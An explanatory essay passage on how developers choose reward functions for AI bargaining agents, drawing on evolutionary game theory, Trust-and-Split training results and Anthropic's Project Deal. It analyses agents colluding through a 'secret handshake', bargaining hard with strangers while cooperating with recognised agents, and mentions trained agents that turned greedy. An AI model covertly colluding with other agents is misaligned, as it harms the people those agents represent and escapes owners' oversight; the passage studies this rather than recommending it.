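A self-interested developer could do even better with an agent that loses reward for accepting less than 90% of the pie. That agent would get 90% from the same proposer, while an envious responder would get only half, because it is no longer behind once the shares are equal.

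If the proposer cannot see α, it makes the same offer to every responder. An envious responder either accepts what an own-share responder would have accepted or refuses and gets nothing. Envy can therefore only reduce its payoff.

A group of envious responders can still raise the offers that everyone receives. Suppose proposers offer 30% because they know that many responders have α = 0.75 and would refuse less. A developer that switches its agent to the own-share reward still gets 30% from these proposers, and also gets something from any who offer less. As more developers switch, eventually fewer than 30% of responders are envious, and proposers go back to offering almost nothing.

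*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) reaches the same conclusion for the ultimatum game, finding that evolution eliminates tough responders unless the proposer directly observes their commitment to refuse low offers.

Toughness is riskier when the proposer doesn't know how much a deal is worth to the responder. In the one-price game from earlier, if an own-share seller knows that the buyer's agent will buy only if it gains at least t, the seller's best price is (1 − t)/2.

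| Minimum gain t | Does the seller know t? | Price | Chance of no sale | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 1/2 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 1/3 | Yes | 1/3 | 67% | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| 2/3 | Yes | 1/6 | 83% | 0.125 | 0.028 |
| 1/3 | No, it assumes 0 | 1/2 | 83% | 0.069 | 0.083 |

The best minimum for the buyer is 1/3. At 2/3, lost purchases cancel the whole benefit of the lower price. If the seller doesn't know about the minimum, the buyer loses purchases without getting a discount. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) likewise found a class of bargaining procedures under which a population settles at moderate toughness when opponents can observe it.

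Even the profitable minimum is costly overall. It raises the buyer's payoff by 0.042 and lowers the seller's by 0.139.

### Tough agents on both sides

The seller's developer can make commitments too. In Schelling's example, if the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000 when the buyer binds himself to pay no more than $16,000, there is no sale. If each side can see what the other has done, the first to commit wins, because the other can only take the offer or leave it. The danger is that both commit before either knows what the other has done, like Schelling's negotiators whose binding letters cross in the post. Two developers who train their agents separately and then release them are in much the same position.

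Suppose each developer gives its agent a minimum share of either 40% or 60%. Two agents with the lower minimum split the pie evenly. If only one has the higher minimum, it gets 60% and the other gets 40%. Two agents with the higher minimum cannot agree and get nothing. Each developer would like its agent to be the only one with the higher minimum. If they cannot settle whose agent that will be, the equilibrium is for each to choose the higher minimum with probability 20%. Negotiations then fail 4% of the time.

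The failure rate depends on how extreme the commitments are. With minimums of 10% and 90%, each developer chooses the higher one with probability 80%, so both do 64% of the time. The average payoff is then 18% of the pie, compared with 50% if both chose the lower one. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* similarly finds that toughness survives in a two-stage game where both sides make demands, and that it can waste almost all the surplus.

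If both agents have envy weights, they cannot deadlock in this way over a known, evenly divisible pie, because neither agent's minimum acceptable share exceeds half. A designer worried about breakdowns might therefore prefer an envy weight to a fixed minimum. But a self-interested developer would choose the fixed minimum whenever it expected the other side to give way.

### Efficient newcomers

If agents benefit from being visibly tough, a market might fill up with tough agents that waste much of the surplus. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) found an opposing effect in a model that allows any preferences, not just a weight on the other side's payoff. When players can see each other's preferences, a population is stable only if its outcome is efficient. When they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the actual payoffs.

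An argument known as the secret handshake explains the first result. Suppose every firm in the earlier example has the weight of −1/3 and earns 13.5. A new type appears that produces 4.5 units against these firms, the same amount they produce, but only 3 units against its own kind. It earns 13.5 against the old type and 18 against its own, so it spreads.

A developer could try the same thing by training an agent to bargain hard with strangers and cooperate with agents it recognises. DiGiovanni and colleagues object that this strategy is more complex than always taking the same action, and show that a large enough penalty for complexity can stop it from spreading. For a large language model, that penalty may be small. A more practical obstacle is that a rival can imitate the signal the agent uses to recognise others and then exploit its cooperation.

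### The choice between three training methods

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* provides the payoffs for a small version of the developers' problem, in which each developer chooses a training method and wants its own agent to earn as many points per round as possible. Piche and colleagues did not analyse it as a game between developers, so the comparisons below are calculated from their averages over eight training runs in Trust-and-Split.

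If two developers can choose only between the own-share and summed rewards, each earns more with the own-share reward, by 10 points against an own-share opponent and by 0.7 against a summed-reward opponent. Both therefore choose the own-share reward and get 27.5 points each, although they would each have got 49.9 if both had chosen the summed reward.

The gain of 0.7 is larger than the standard deviations between runs (0.3 and 0.1), but it is small because coins are worth only a tenth as much to the player with the losing hand, who therefore gains little by grabbing them. The stronger reason to choose own share is the risk of meeting a greedy agent, so a modest fine for greed would not be enough. With a fine of 1 point per round, a developer would still do better with the summed reward only if it were at least 97% sure that its opponent used it too.

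Reciprocal training is the best reply to itself. Against a reciprocal opponent, a reciprocal agent earns 41.6 points, a summed-reward agent 37.1 and an own-share agent 30.0. Own-share training is also still the best reply to itself, because an own-share agent earns 27.5 points against an own-share opponent, while a reciprocal agent earns 26.2. Developers could therefore settle on either method, and no developer would gain by being the only one to switch.

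It wouldn't take many reciprocal agents to make reciprocity worthwhile. If a fraction p of opponents are reciprocal and the rest are own-share, reciprocal training gains 11.6 points in the first kind of match and loses 1.3 in the second. It comes out ahead once

11.6p > 1.3(1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 10%. Summed-reward opponents make this harder, since own share earns 5.7 points more than reciprocity against them. In a market with 50% summed-reward agents, 30% own-share agents and 20% reciprocal ones, own share would be the better choice. Agents that are generous to everyone thus make greed more profitable for other developers.

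Some of these gaps lie within the spread between runs. Own share's 1.3-point advantage over reciprocity has a standard deviation of 1.4, though there is good reason to expect such a gap because the reciprocal agent is generous in the first round. The 4.5-point gap between reciprocal and summed-reward training is much less certain, with standard deviations of 8.5 and 9.6. Where reciprocity does better than own share, its 11.6-point advantage is larger than the spread. Much of the variation comes from the two reciprocal runs that turned greedy. If those two scored exactly as own-share agents do, a developer that discarded them would gain about 15.5 points and lose 1.7, which leaves the 10% threshold almost unchanged.

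Split No-Comm, the game without messages, has the same two equilibria if its hand-written greedy and cooperative programs are used in place of trained agents. A reciprocal agent scores 23.3 points more than a greedy one against a reciprocal opponent and 0.5 points less against a greedy opponent, so reciprocity would have the higher average score if more than about 2% of opponents were reciprocal.

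Computing time gives a developer little reason to choose greedy training either. Piche and colleagues report that a Trust-and-Split run takes about 48 hours on one H100 chip with either method, although a developer would have to repeat the reciprocal runs that fail.

The own-share agents in this comparison trained against copies of themselves, whereas the own-share attacker that trained against a frozen reciprocal agent learned to cooperate. A developer that can train its agent against rivals' reciprocal agents might therefore get it to cooperate without changing its reward or knowing the rivals' payoffs. But this agent may not learn to retaliate if its training partners rarely take advantage of it first.

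### People on the other side

A selfish agent never loses a deal in these games, but human opponents can walk away from a bad offer. In the experiments with human opponents, selfish agents lost so many deals that they earned their owners about as much as fair or prosocial agents did. A developer that cares only about money would then have little reason to choose a selfish agent.

A proposer can't see how much a particular person resents a low offer, but it can learn from people's refusals that many do, which gives people some protection against low offers. Someone who sends an own-share agent to bargain in their place may give up this protection, because an ideal own-share agent accepts any gain.

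### People who instruct agents

Most people who use a negotiating agent will write instructions for it, not train it. Recent experiments suggest that they often misjudge which instructions will work best. In an online competition in February 2025, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, according to MIT Sloan, although many of the participants who wrote the agents' prompts had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. A warm manner doesn't require a generous reward, since an agent can be polite and still hold out for a good price.

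In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. The agents received their instructions in advance and closed deals without checking with their owners. Some owners told their agents to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. After adjusting for those prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on sale prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less either.

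The choice of model mattered more. For the same item, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12. Yet owners rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant even. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

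The evolutionary argument assumes that agents with higher payoffs become more common. This may not happen if customers cannot tell which agent earned them more. They may choose one for its manner or its price, and developers will train for those instead. A company that runs thousands of negotiations could compare average payoffs, so the theory probably describes large commercial users better than individuals.

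People also differ in how well they can instruct an agent. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) had people write instructions for buyer and seller agents and compared the results with those of negotiations between people. The agents' results were, if anything, more varied. Who wrote the instructions affected the results as much as, and often more than, the information or code that the agents shared.

Many users may not want to give an agent full authority. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisors, coaches and delegates in negotiations among several parties. People preferred an advisor they controlled, although groups reached the highest average surplus when they could delegate. Keeping control protects the user from a bad deal but weakens any commitment the agent makes, because the other side knows the user can overrule the agent.

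### Showing the other side the reward

Developers could make an agent's reward visible by publishing it or having an auditor certify it. Schelling similarly argued that a negotiator can prove their costs and income by showing audited accounts. Anthropic writes that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet.

Disclosure would not necessarily make bargaining more cooperative, because in the one-offer game a responder gains from envy only if its reward is disclosed. The proposer would rather not know the responder's reward, and would benefit from showing that it makes the same offer regardless of any certificate. Schelling observed that a negotiator known to be unreachable has this advantage, because the other side's commitment cannot deter him from making his own. But disclosure also helps cooperative agents find each other, which is how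 efficient newcomers spread in Dekel and colleagues' model.

How much the information reveals seems to matter more than how often it is available. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, points out that, in that model, a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences can upset an otherwise stable equilibrium even if players rarely receive it. Pardo also shows that an almost uninformative signal, however often players receive it, cannot upset a strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing its action. By this reasoning, occasional thorough audits could change which agents succeed, while a vague label such as "trained to be fair" on every agent would not.

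An auditor would have to test the finished agent against greedy and cooperative opponents as well as check the reward formula, because the same formula can produce different agents, as happened in the failed reciprocal runs. The auditor would also have to confirm that the agent in use is the one it tested. For a tough commitment to be credible, the auditor would also need to check whether the owner can overrule the agent during a negotiation.
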